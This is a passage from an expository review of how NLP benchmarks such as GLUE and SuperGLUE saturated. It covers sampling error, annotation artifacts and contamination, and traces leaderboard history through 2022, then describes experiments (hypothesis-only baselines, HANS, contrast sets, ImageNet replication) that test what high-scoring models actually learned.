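# Why AI benchmarks such as GLUE and SuperGLUE stopped measuring progress, and what a historical review of narrow benchmarks could show

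## What a benchmark measures and how it can stop measuring

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Two benchmarks for written English, GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation, 2018) and SuperGLUE (2019), became standard measures of progress in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. AI models matched the human scores on each within about two years. Yet *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) pointed to ample evidence that top-scoring systems could still fail badly on simple examples of the skills being tested. A system can score well without having those skills because a benchmark has several parts, and each can go wrong separately.

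### The parts of a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that represents one or more tasks and that a research community has adopted for comparing methods. A task is a skill tested in a given format. In an example from Bowman and Dahl, the task is answering multiple-choice questions about a passage, and the Cosmos benchmark turns it into a concrete test with a particular sample of English personal narratives and a count of correct answers. Only the concrete test can produce a score, and there is no general way to prove that it faithfully measures the abstract skill.

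The test set holds the examples that count towards the score, and builders are supposed to keep them out of a system's training. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2026) reduces benchmarking to one procedure, which is to split the data in two, allow any method on the training part, rank models on the test part and let their builders compete. This arrangement dates from the 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored speech recognition and machine translation contests with public training data, enrolled competitors and a referee who did the scoring. Raji and colleagues report that researchers who had compared results about twice a year could then check their work every hour.

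A metric turns a system's outputs into a number. The usual metric for speech transcription is the word error rate, which is the number of words the program substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Every metric has a floor and a ceiling, which may differ from the ends of its scale. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that on a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of each answer, random guessing earns 50%, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect system from scoring 100%. The headroom is the distance from the best current score to the ceiling. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions, and it may be well below the ceiling.

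When a benchmark contains several datasets, its designers also need a rule for combining the results, usually a plain average. The combined scores go on a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems, and the best score published up to a given date is called the state of the art. Combining the scores loses much of the information in them, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) traces this loss to the structure of leaderboards. With a plain average, a program that scores 90 on one task and 50 on another ranks the same as one that scores 70 on both.

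### Narrow benchmarks and suites

A narrow benchmark tests one kind of task, such as playing chess, transcribing speech or classifying sentences as favourable or unfavourable. A suite combines several tests and averages their scores. GLUE has nine tasks and SuperGLUE has eight.

The claim attached to the score also differs. For a transcription benchmark, someone has to check that the recordings resemble the speech the program will be used on. A suite offered as a measure of general language understanding also needs an argument that its tasks represent understanding as a whole. Raji and colleagues find no such argument behind GLUE or ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They say the choice of tasks looks like a convenience sample, drawn from whatever the builders had at hand. They grant that transferring linguistic knowledge from one task to another is a specific and possibly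 well-defined kind of generality, which a suite could in principle test.

Narrow benchmarks are not always relevant either. Machine-learning researchers worked for years on small standard datasets of irises and mushrooms, and the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff complained that this work had no visible effect on botany or mycology. Suites also have practical advantages. Ott and colleagues compared twenty heavily used datasets with twenty little-used ones and found that the popular ones tended to contain more component tests. They recommend including several components, partly because a specialised system will then take longer to saturate the benchmark. But a suite's average score is harder to interpret over time. In a suite of nine tasks, a 45-point gain on one task raises the average by five points, the same as a five-point gain on all nine.

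### Four ways of failing

Suppose a test asks programs to read 1,000 handwritten postcodes, and the answer key is wrong on five of them. A program that reads every postcode correctly scores 99.5%. Once several programs score 99.4% or 99.5%, the test has nothing left to measure. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best systems score close to the ceiling and the differences between them are not statistically distinguishable. Matching human performance is not enough for saturation, since two systems may both beat the human baseline and still differ clearly from each other.

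Sampling error can also hide differences between programs, whether their scores are high or low. On a test of 164 questions, one program might answer 82 correctly and another 79, a gap of less than two percentage points. By the calculation in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a score at that level has a standard error of about four points, which is the typical amount it would change with a new set of similar questions. Comparing the programs question by question removes some of the uncertainty, because questions that both got right or both got wrong cancel out, but a margin of three questions is still too small to show which program is better.

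Real benchmarks have had this problem. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues estimated the smallest true improvement that a standard statistical test would detect 80% of the time on each GLUE task scored by accuracy. On WNLI, the smallest task with 147 items, it was 5.3 percentage points, but published improvements averaged 1.7. On QQP, with 390,965 items, a tenth of a point was enough. Detecting progress also takes more test data as systems improve. Going from 80% to 81% correct removes one error in twenty, as does going from 98% to 98.1%, but Bowman and Dahl note that detecting the second gain reliably takes about a hundred times as much test data.

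Even a large benchmark may not reliably distinguish models with adjacent ranks. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a 2024 table of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent ranks were not statistically significant. He had only the overall scores, and reasoned that a more sensitive test using answers to individual questions would find at most three such gaps. Scores are also noisy because language models can answer the same question differently on different runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that this variation is typically larger than the variation due to which questions are on the test. Testers can average it out over repeated runs.

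Akhtar and colleagues use "stagnation" to describe a benchmark on which the best systems are indistinguishable but still score far below the ceiling. The cause may be noise, a test too coarse to detect real differences between the systems, or a real limit of current methods. Later systems may again score differently from one another on the same questions.

A model's score can also rise without the model gaining the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. If the writers of a reading test tend to use the word "never" when they make up false statements about a passage, a program that marks every statement containing "never" as false may score 85% without reading the passage. This kind of pattern is called an annotation artifact. Contamination has a similar effect: if a model was trained on web pages that contain the test items or close copies of them, it can reproduce answers it could not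 have worked out. Competition makes both problems more likely because builders keep whatever raises the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The problem here is a lack of construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. Bowman and Dahl know of no simple test for it, and benchmarks often come with no evidence of it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and slightly under half offered neither an argument nor data to show that they measured it. Checking a new benchmark against an old one does not help much if nobody has validated the old one. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) therefore uses the results of 53 models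 on 56 benchmarks to compare groups of tests. Tests that claim to measure similar concepts should agree with one another and diverge from tests of something else.

A score that reaches the ceiling may have measured the ability all the way up. If the postcodes are a fair sample, programs that score 99.5% can read postcodes, and Akhtar and colleagues say that such a task can count as solved. But if the score has stopped tracking the ability, high values do not show success. The earlier rise may not have been progress either, since nobody knows when the programs began to rely on "never". A system can also reach the ceiling through shortcuts, and its score then looks just like mastery. Distinguishing the two cases takes evidence from outside the leaderboard, such as results on new examples without the telltale pattern.

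The last way a benchmark can stop measuring progress is that researchers stop running new systems on it. Say that five groups publish results on a test of recognising birdsong between 2012 and 2015, the best at 71%, and then turn to other problems. Ten years later the best published score is still 71%, although a modern system might well reach 95% if anyone tested it. Ott and colleagues list three reasons why a curve of best scores goes flat: the technology has stalled, researchers have lost interest, or the ceiling has been reached. Of the 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and NLP that they examined, only 51% had results from three or more dates. Some results are missing because their source, the online repository Papers With Code, is incomplete. In a spot check, it contained roughly a third of the record-setting results.

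### Ranking, tracking and forecasting

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that developers use benchmarks to compare models, measure their performance, track progress and find weaknesses. Forecasters also use them to predict milestones, which are achievements that can be defined independently of any trend line, such as a program beating the world chess champion. A test can be good for one of these purposes and poor for another.

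Ranking today's systems is the least demanding use of a benchmark, because only the order of the scores has to be right. *Position* (2025), which otherwise objects to testing AI with exams made for humans, cites work that tested models on new versions of the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The models' accuracy scores changed, but their order stayed the same. The paper accepts this as support for ranking models only when they learned from the same data. Ranking also requires discriminative power, the ability to separate better systems from worse ones beyond chance. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares how widely a benchmark spreads models apart with how much their scores fluctuate between training steps. Across 30 benchmarks and 375 models, benchmarks with a higher ratio of spread to fluctuation were more reliable guides for decisions that developers base on small trial models.

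Tracking progress over years has different requirements. The test and its conditions have to stay the same, the scale has to fit both weak early systems and strong later ones, and researchers have to keep reporting results. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* takes up this distinction from the linguist Mark Liberman, who holds that research lasting decades needs an efficient metric that roughly tracks improvement. The word error rate is one such metric, though it treats every word as equally important. BLEU, which scores a machine translation by its overlap with a reference translation, is another. BLEU was useful for following the field over the long term, but it no longer accurately identifies the best translation systems. Even so, 82% of machine-translation papers in 2019 and 2020 relied on it alone.

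The four failures do unequal damage. Sampling error makes a ranking unreliable long before it obscures a history of progress, because an uncertainty of four points matters little when scores rise from 40% to 90% over ten years. Once scores reach a ceiling, the benchmark is no longer useful for either purpose, but this does not affect the earlier record. Shortcuts are probably worst for the history, since they change what the score means along the way, while abandonment only ends the record early.

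Forecasting needs everything that tracking needs, plus a known link between the score and the event being forecast. Forecasters must be able to say in advance which score would amount to the milestone, and that score has to lie below the benchmark's ceiling. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) argue in *Forecasting AI Progress* that extending a trend line is easy, and that the hard part is finding an indicator that has enough data and also signals something that matters to decision makers. These two requirements are in tension. Language models get smoothly better at predicting the next word as computing power increases, but nobody knows quite what a given level of prediction implies for useful tasks, and scores on the tasks themselves often change abruptly. Even the meaning of "human level" shifts when a test poorly represents what people do.

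Chess met these conditions unusually well. Programs could be rated on the scale already used for human players, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues credit a 1995 textbook with extrapolating those ratings to correctly predict a machine's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997. SuperGLUE, by contrast, had almost no room left for higher scores two years after its release. Why did some measures keep tracking progress until the event people wanted to predict, while others reached their limit first?

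## GLUE and SuperGLUE from release to disuse

### Nine tasks and one average

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE* to reward language models that could carry knowledge of English from one task to another. Hardly any such models existed yet. Most did a single task and struggled with text unlike their training examples. The team combined nine tasks and deliberately included some with very little training data, because a model that learned those tasks from scratch would probably do badly.

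All nine GLUE tasks reuse datasets that researchers already regarded as difficult and interesting. In CoLA, a program judges whether a string of words is a grammatical sentence, and in SST-2, whether a line from a film review is favourable. In MRPC, QQP and STS-B, it judges how close two sentences or questions are in meaning. The other four, MNLI, QNLI, RTE and WNLI, are inference tasks, which mostly involve deciding whether one piece of text follows from another.

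In one RTE item, a news sentence reports that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer. The program must determine whether it follows that Christopher Reeve had an accident. He did, but the sentence does not mention it, so the correct answer is no. WNLI tests whether a program can resolve pronouns that readers resolve with everyday knowledge. In Microsoft's example, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the word "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. GLUE turns such a sentence into a pair by replacing the pronoun with one of the candidates, and the program must determine whether the new sentence follows from the original.

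Research teams ran their systems on the test items and uploaded the answers to the GLUE website, which scored them. The correct answers to the test items in four of the datasets (CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI) had never been public. The GLUE score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores. Where a task has two metrics, the site averages those first. QQP has more than 2,500 times as many test items as WNLI, but the two count equally.

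GLUE also came with a diagnostic set of 1,100 examples, which the team wrote to test features of language such as double negation. Each pair of sentences supplies two examples, one for whether the second sentence follows from the first and one for the reverse. The set did not count towards the GLUE average. Scores on it are correlations, with 0 for uninformed guessing and 1 for perfect answers. Six NLP researchers averaged 0.80 on a sample of the set, and the best of the first systems scored 0.28.

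The best average score at GLUE's launch was 70.0. On WNLI, none of the first systems did better than always choosing the more common answer, which is right 65.1% of the time.

### How systems passed the human score on GLUE

In 2018, two new models raised the best GLUE score, OpenAI's GPT to 72.8 and Google's BERT to about 80. Both learned first from large amounts of unlabelled text. BERT, for example, learned to predict hidden words in a passage from the rest of the passage. Researchers then trained a copy of either model further on the labelled examples for one task, a step known as fine-tuning. A complete GLUE entry could therefore consist of nine separately tuned copies of the same model.

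GLUE had no human baseline for its nine tasks until Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured one in *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired crowdworkers, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and took the majority answer of five workers on up to 500 test items. People scored 87.1, while the leading system on 24 May 2019, an early version of Microsoft's MT-DNN, scored 83.9. People were ahead on six of the nine tasks, mostly by a few points, but they led by 30.8 points on WNLI because the systems still did no better than giving the same answer every time.

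Models were already well ahead of human workers on QQP, which asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Nangia and Bowman had trouble writing instructions that matched the dataset's labels, and their workers saw 20 examples while the models trained on 364,000. When they cut BERT's training data to 500 examples, its score on one of QQP's two metrics fell from 72.1 to 51.2, below the workers' 59.5. The models' lead on this task therefore came at least partly from learning how the dataset's makers applied their labels. Nangia and Bowman called their human estimate conservative but still concluded that GLUE had little headroom left.

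Thirteen days later, on 6 June 2019, a new version of MT-DNN scored 87.6. Microsoft attributed the gain mainly to a new method for WNLI that compares the meaning of the pronoun with that of each candidate. The model's WNLI score rose from 65.1 to 89.0, which added about 2.7 points to the nine-task average. Without that increase, MT-DNN would have scored roughly 84.9, below the human baseline. Many earlier entries had submitted the more common answer for every WNLI item, so part of the gain came from a team attempting a task that others had skipped.

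By early July another model, XLNet, had reached 88.4. The best systems now scored 1.3 points higher than people when averaged across tasks, but outscored them on only four tasks. They scored 0.42 on the diagnostic set, still far below the researchers' 0.80. They had improved on double negation but did no better than chance on some other features of language.

### Choosing harder tasks

The team that built GLUE had started on a replacement before any system passed the human score. The first version of *SuperGLUE* appeared in May 2019, when people still led by more than three points on GLUE. In the version published at NeurIPS later that year, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues wrote that GLUE was no longer suitable for measuring progress, although the field was still far from its larger aims. They wanted the new benchmark to be simple and hard to game.

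The SuperGLUE team kept the two GLUE tasks that were hardest for machines, RTE and the Winograd pronouns, and reformatted the second as WSC. They looked for the rest through an open call to researchers, which brought in about 30 proposals. Each task had to be too hard for current systems but doable for most college-educated English speakers, and its automatic scores had to agree with human judgement. Many proposals failed because of licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for machines to improve. The team tested each remaining task on a BERT-based system and a group of people, and dropped it if people needed extensive training or the system already did well.

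The team kept six new tasks. In BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD, a system answers questions about a passage. CB is another inference task. In COPA, the system chooses the likelier cause or effect of an event, and in WiC it judges whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The team had no fair way to decide which tasks mattered more, so they again weighted all of them equally. They limited each user to two submissions a day and six a month, which made it harder to improve a system by trial and error against the hidden answers. They also banned using the unlabelled test items to build a system.

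When SuperGLUE launched, the strongest baseline, BERT with extra training on related datasets, scored 71.5 and people scored 89.8. The gap was this large partly because the team had looked for tasks on which BERT was weak and people were strong.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues expected the gaps between systems and people to be difficult to close. The gaps were around 10 points on BoolQ, CB, RTE and WiC and about 35 on WSC, where people made no mistakes. On GLUE's version of RTE, the best systems had already risen from about 56% to 86.3%, against 93.6% for people, and the team thought the remaining gap would close slowly.

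### The crossing of January 2021

Models passed the human average about 20 months after the first version of the SuperGLUE paper. Google's T5, which has 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), came within half a point of it at 89.3. Google's T5 + Meena, which scored 90.2, passed the human average around the turn of 2021, and so did Microsoft's DeBERTa, a descendant of BERT with 1.5 billion parameters.

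*DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that its single model passed the human score of 89.8 on SuperGLUE on 29 December 2020, scoring 89.9. By 6 January 2021, an ensemble, which combines several trained versions of the model, led the leaderboard with 90.3. VentureBeat credited both companies' models with being the first to pass the human score but did not say which did so first.

The table below breaks down the half-point lead of 6 January by task, comparing the DeBERTa ensemble with people and with the strongest baseline at launch. Where a task has two metrics, the figure is their average.

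| Task | What the program has to do | Best baseline, 2019 | People | DeBERTa ensemble | DeBERTa minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 79.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| CB | Judge whether a speaker is committed to a claim | 87.6 | 97.4 | 96.7 | −0.7 |
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 73.8 | 100.0 | 98.4 | −1.6 |
| MultiRC | Mark every correct answer to a question about a paragraph | 47.1 | 66.9 | 76.0 | +9.1 |
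| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name in a sentence about a news story | 71.7 | 91.5 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
| RTE | Judge whether a statement follows from a text | 79.0 | 93.6 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
| WiC | Say whether a word has the same sense twice | 69.5 | 80.0 | 77.5 | −2.5 |
| WSC | Say what a pronoun refers to | 64.3 | 100.0 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
| Average | | 71.5 | 89.8 | 90.3 | +0.5 |

People still scored higher than DeBERTa on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa's leads on the other three totaled 13.3 points and its deficits totaled 9.3, which gave it a half-point lead in the eight-task average. MultiRC accounted for 9.1 of the 13.3 points. Without that task, people would have had the higher average, 93.1 to 92.3. T5 + Meena also trailed people on the same five tasks and led by 8.8 points on MultiRC.

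MultiRC gives several candidate answers to each question, and any number of them may be correct. One of its two metrics gives credit only if the program marks all the candidates for a question correctly. DeBERTa did this on 63.7% of the questions and people on 51.9%. The human figure came from an earlier study and a smaller version of the test set, so the two percentages do not cover exactly the same questions. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, published in 2023, argues that SuperGLUE's human baselines are unreliable in general.

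The average also depended on how much room each task left above the human score. People scored 100 on both COPA and WSC, so a system could at best tie them there, and any overall lead had to come from the other six tasks. A system with perfect scores would have led people by a total of about 82 points across the eight tasks, with 33 of those points coming from MultiRC, more than from any other task.

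From 2019 to 2021, SuperGLUE scores rose on every task. DeBERTa beat the launch baseline by 8 points on WiC and by more than 20 on COPA, MultiRC, ReCoRD and WSC. On RTE, where the designers had expected slow progress, it scored within half a point of people. The average gain of 18.8 points summarises this broad improvement reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to whether machines had overtaken people, because that depended on a much smaller difference and on one unusual task.

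Whether people or DeBERTa ranked first on SuperGLUE depended more on which tasks were included than on how the scores were averaged. In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) recalculated the rankings of May 2021 with the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, so that a very low score on one task lowers the result more. People returned to first place on SuperGLUE, with 88.7 against 87.6 for DeBERTa, and rose from 16th place to first on GLUE. But the recalculation included the diagnostic sets, which the official scores leave out, and on SuperGLUE's main diagnostic set people scored 76.6 and DeBERTa 66.7. With only the eight scored tasks, the geometric mean gives DeBERTa 89.9 and people 89.1. That lead is wider than the official one because the geometric mean gives more effect to people's lowest score, which is on MultiRC.

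Microsoft's researchers called the result an important milestone toward general AI, but in the same announcement they wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding. They explained that people can use what they know from other tasks to do a new one with few or no examples. SuperGLUE did not test this ability directly, since systems could learn from the full training set that came with each task.

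Sam Bowman of New York University, who had worked on both benchmarks, told VentureBeat that the result reflected real innovations, including learning from unlabelled text and better ways of adapting a model to a task. Two years earlier, the tasks had been among the hardest of their kind that were freely available. He saw no reason to expect further progress on SuperGLUE beyond a small remaining margin, and no successor was coming soon.

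### The last leaders

Later scores supported his view. *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes Vega v1, which led GLUE on 1 January 2022 with 91.3, and eight other leading systems. All nine scored within one point of each other, and the runner-up had 91.2. Vega v1 ranked first because of WNLI, GLUE's smallest task, where it scored 97.9 against the runner-up's 95.9, a difference of about three sentences. With the runner-up's WNLI score, it would have had about 91.0 and lost the lead.

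The team had used a special method, transductive fine-tuning, on this task. The model first predicts the answers to the test items, and the team then trains it further on the ordinary training data and those predictions. They repeat the two steps until the model stops changing. The method does not need the true test answers, but it adapts the model to the particular sentences in the test, so some of the gain may not carry over to other sentences of the same kind.

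On SuperGLUE the same group led on 8 October 2022 with Vega v2, also at 91.3. In the 21 months since the DeBERTa ensemble, the best score had risen by one point. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution*, list these leaders:

| System | SuperGLUE score, 8 October 2022 |
|---|---|
| Vega v2 | 91.3 |
| ST-MoE-32B | 91.2 |
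| Turing NLR v5 | 90.9 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 90.6 |
| PaLM 540B | 90.4 |
| People | 89.8 |

Vega v2 would have fallen behind ST-MoE-32B if it had got two more WSC sentences wrong, since each is worth a little under a tenth of a point on the overall average. All five systems still trailed people on WiC, where the best system scored 77.7 and people scored 80.0. On COPA and WSC, the systems scored close to 100. There was still some room for improvement, but the leading systems were no longer improving much.

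Zhong and colleagues also applied transductive fine-tuning to several SuperGLUE tasks, to reduce the difference between training and test text. SuperGLUE's rules prohibited using test items for this, even without their answers. The report describes the input only as "downstream seed" data, so it is unclear whether test items were included.

Vega v2 has 6 billion parameters and Google's PaLM has 540 billion. Zhong and colleagues concluded that making models ever larger might not be cost-effective. This may be true for a team that wants a high SuperGLUE score, but it is weak as a general conclusion. Five very different systems finish within a point of each other on SuperGLUE, so the test cannot show what else the largest of them can do.

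The way people used language models was also changing. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 had popularised prompting, in which the user writes an instruction, perhaps with a few examples, and a single general model answers without further training. GLUE and SuperGLUE suited the older practice of fine-tuning, in which a team adapts a model to each task and submits all the results together. Both benchmarks supplied training sets for this, and SuperGLUE's own baselines used a separate copy of BERT for every task.

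A prompted model can still take such a test, but its score is harder to interpret, because a low score might only mean that the prompt did not convey the labelling rule. Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers had roughly the same problem. They were given short instructions and a few examples, and they did poorly on QQP because they could not work out how the dataset's makers distinguished similar questions from identical ones. The format was also too limited for models that write essays or computer programs. GLUE accepts only labels and similarity scores for sentences and pairs of sentences, and SuperGLUE's designers rejected some tasks that involve writing text because no automatic metric measured the quality of the results well enough.

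The last GLUE and SuperGLUE leaders described here date from 2022, and a score of 91.3 on either benchmark does not show how well the language models of 2026 understand what they read.

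## Experiments on what high-scoring models had learned

A GLUE score shows how often a model answers correctly, but not how it reaches its answers. From 2018 on, researchers investigated this by changing the tests. Some hid part of each question or wrote questions on which a suspected shortcut would fail. Others collected new questions similar to the original ones to find out whether models had adapted to the originals.

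### Answering with half the question missing

Researchers call the first text in an inference item the premise and the second the hypothesis. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the correct label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* with fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text. They trained it on hypotheses and their correct labels, without the premises.

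"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" tested whether a classifier could label examples from SNLI and MultiNLI, the source of GLUE's MNLI task, without seeing the premises. In both datasets, each hypothesis is labeled as necessarily true given its premise, possibly true, or contradicting it. Always choosing the most common label scores about 35%. The classifier fastText, trained only on the hypotheses, scored 67.0% on SNLI. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the kinds of text it had trained on and 52.3% on other kinds.

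The crowdworkers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses had habits that left clues to the labels. They read a premise and wrote one true, one uncertain and one false sentence about it. One premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. The worker's true sentence said that there were at least three people on the dock. The uncertain one added a motive, that she was providing for her family, and the false one added a "not". Across SNLI, "nobody" and "no" were signs of a false hypothesis. So was "cat", probably because many of the photo captions used as premises described dogs. Some habits may have come from the instructions, in which an example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". "Animals" and "outdoors" both became signs of a true hypothesis.

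Blind guessing among three labels gets a third of the items right, so these clues account for only part of fastText's 53.9% accuracy on MultiNLI. If the clues fully determined the label of some items and fastText guessed on the rest, they would determine about 31% of MultiNLI and half of SNLI. This is a rough estimate, since most clues only make a label more likely.

Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether models that saw both sentences relied on the same clues, by dividing the test items according to whether fastText had answered them correctly. The best of three full models scored 87.6% on the MultiNLI items that fastText got right and 64.1% on those it got wrong. They concluded that such models depend heavily on annotation artifacts. The gap is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an item whose hypothesis gives away the answer may also be easier for a model that reads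 the premise. A model that used only fastText's clues would have scored close to zero on the items fastText got wrong, so the full model must have learned something about how the two sentences relate.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar check on ten datasets with a neural network. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had written the hypotheses for the dataset, but automatically built datasets could have the same flaw. On one of these, SPR, the network scored 86.6% without the premises, while the best published result was 80.6%. It did no better than guessing the most common label on the other four datasets, including DPR, which tests what a pronoun refers to, much as GLUE's WNLI does. How high a model can score without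 the premises depends on how the dataset was built, and a half-input baseline is an easy way to measure this. Researchers still use the method. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) includes a hypothesis-only version of ELECTRA, a language model from 2020.

### When matching words give the wrong answer

A half-input baseline shows that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not whether a given model uses it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models treated a hypothesis as true whenever all its words appeared in the premise, and in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* they wrote test items that would reveal this shortcut.

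The hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" follows from the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", and the shortcut gives the right answer. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the hypothesis no longer follows, because the judge did the paying. The shortcut still gives the answer "follows" because the words are the same.

Training on MNLI does little to discourage this shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training items where it gives the right answer and 261 where it fails. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise, so a model could get them right with another crude rule, which labels a pair a contradiction when the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks.

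The HANS test set has 30,000 items generated from sentence templates. In half of them, the hypothesis follows from the premise. The set also covers two special cases of word overlap. In one, the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced", although it was the doctor who danced. In the other, the hypothesis is a complete clause within the premise, such as "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

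McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The best, a small version of BERT, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On the HANS items where the hypothesis follows, it was right at least 95% of the time. Where the hypothesis does not follow, it was right on 16% of the general overlap items, 4% of the unbroken-run items and 16% of the clause items. Guessing would give 50%. BERT got every item wrong when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, for example from "The judge called the lawyer" to "The lawyer called the judge".

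HANS is also harder than MNLI for people. Crowdworkers scored 76% on a sample and three linguists scored 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes did not come from the overlap shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT to find out whether it was incapable of using word order or had just not learned to use it for this task. They added 30,000 new examples built on the HANS templates, equal to about 8% of the MNLI training set. BERT then answered nearly every HANS item correctly, while its MNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%. A model that failed nearly all the misleading items therefore scored almost the same on MNLI as one that passed them.

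BERT may have partly memorised the templates. McCoy and colleagues checked this with another group's test of comparisons, such as one animal being nastier than another. On items where the hypothesis does not follow, the added training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short items but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. BERT had learned something beyond the templates but did not apply it reliably. HANS results are also weak evidence of how often BERT would go wrong on ordinary text, where sentences like these are rare.

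### Small edits that change the answer

HANS can only detect shortcuts that its designers thought of. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) used a more general method. Researchers who knew a dataset well, usually the people who built it, made small edits to existing test items, typically so that the correct answer changed. One item says that Colonel Collins followed a normal career "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", and the model must put the two events in order. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order. The rest of the sentence is unchanged, so any clue in it now points to the wrong answer.

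Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets. The editors chose their changes without looking for a model's mistakes, so the results do not depend on one system's weaknesses. Models at or near the state of the art lost between 4.6 and 25.7 points. On BoolQ, SuperGLUE's yes-or-no reading task, RoBERTa (an improved version of BERT) fell from 86.1% to 71.1%. It answered the original question and all its edited versions correctly in 59.0% of cases, which is a strict measure because each original had about five edited versions and one mistake was enough to fail.

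The edited questions might simply have been harder, so Gardner and colleagues tested people on four of the datasets, though not on BoolQ. The people tested were researchers who had not written the edits.

| Dataset | Task | Model, original items | Model, edited items | People, original items | People, edited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Judge whether a film review is favourable | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
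| PERSPECTRUM | Say whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref | Answer questions that require tracking who is who | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES | Apply a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

Models' scores fell more than people's on all four datasets. On Quoref, people's scores fell by 6.8 points, so some of the model's 15.1-point drop probably came from harder questions. The IMDb result matters most for the history of GLUE, because GLUE's SST-2 task also uses film reviews. BERT was half a point behind people on the original reviews but almost ten points behind on the edited ones, so a leaderboard with only the original reviews would not have shown the larger gap.

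A good score on the edited items in a contrast set would still not prove that a model has the intended ability, because nobody can write every relevant variation. Gardner and colleagues therefore say that contrast sets can only reveal failures.

### New questions of the same kind

A model may also have adapted to the particular items in a test, either through contamination or through a form of overfitting in which its developers kept adjusting it to score well on them. Researchers can check for both by collecting new items in the same way as the originals and comparing the scores. This method does not detect annotation artifacts, because new writers following the same instructions will probably leave the same clues.

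Researchers had tuned image recognition systems to the same ImageNet photographs for almost ten years, so there was good reason to check for overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new test images by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs of a similar age from the same website, Flickr, and paid crowdworkers to pick out those that showed the right object.

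Every model did worse on the new photographs than on the old ones. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about one point, too small to explain these drops. Either the models had adapted to the old photographs or the new ones were harder.

Recht and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing dozens of models from different years. The models kept almost the same order, and their scores lay close to a straight line:

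new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, a model that scored 70% on the old images would score 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would score 68.6%, so a ten-point lead would grow to 11.1 points. If later models had improved mainly by adapting to the old photographs, much of their lead would have disappeared on new ones. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images, each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one.

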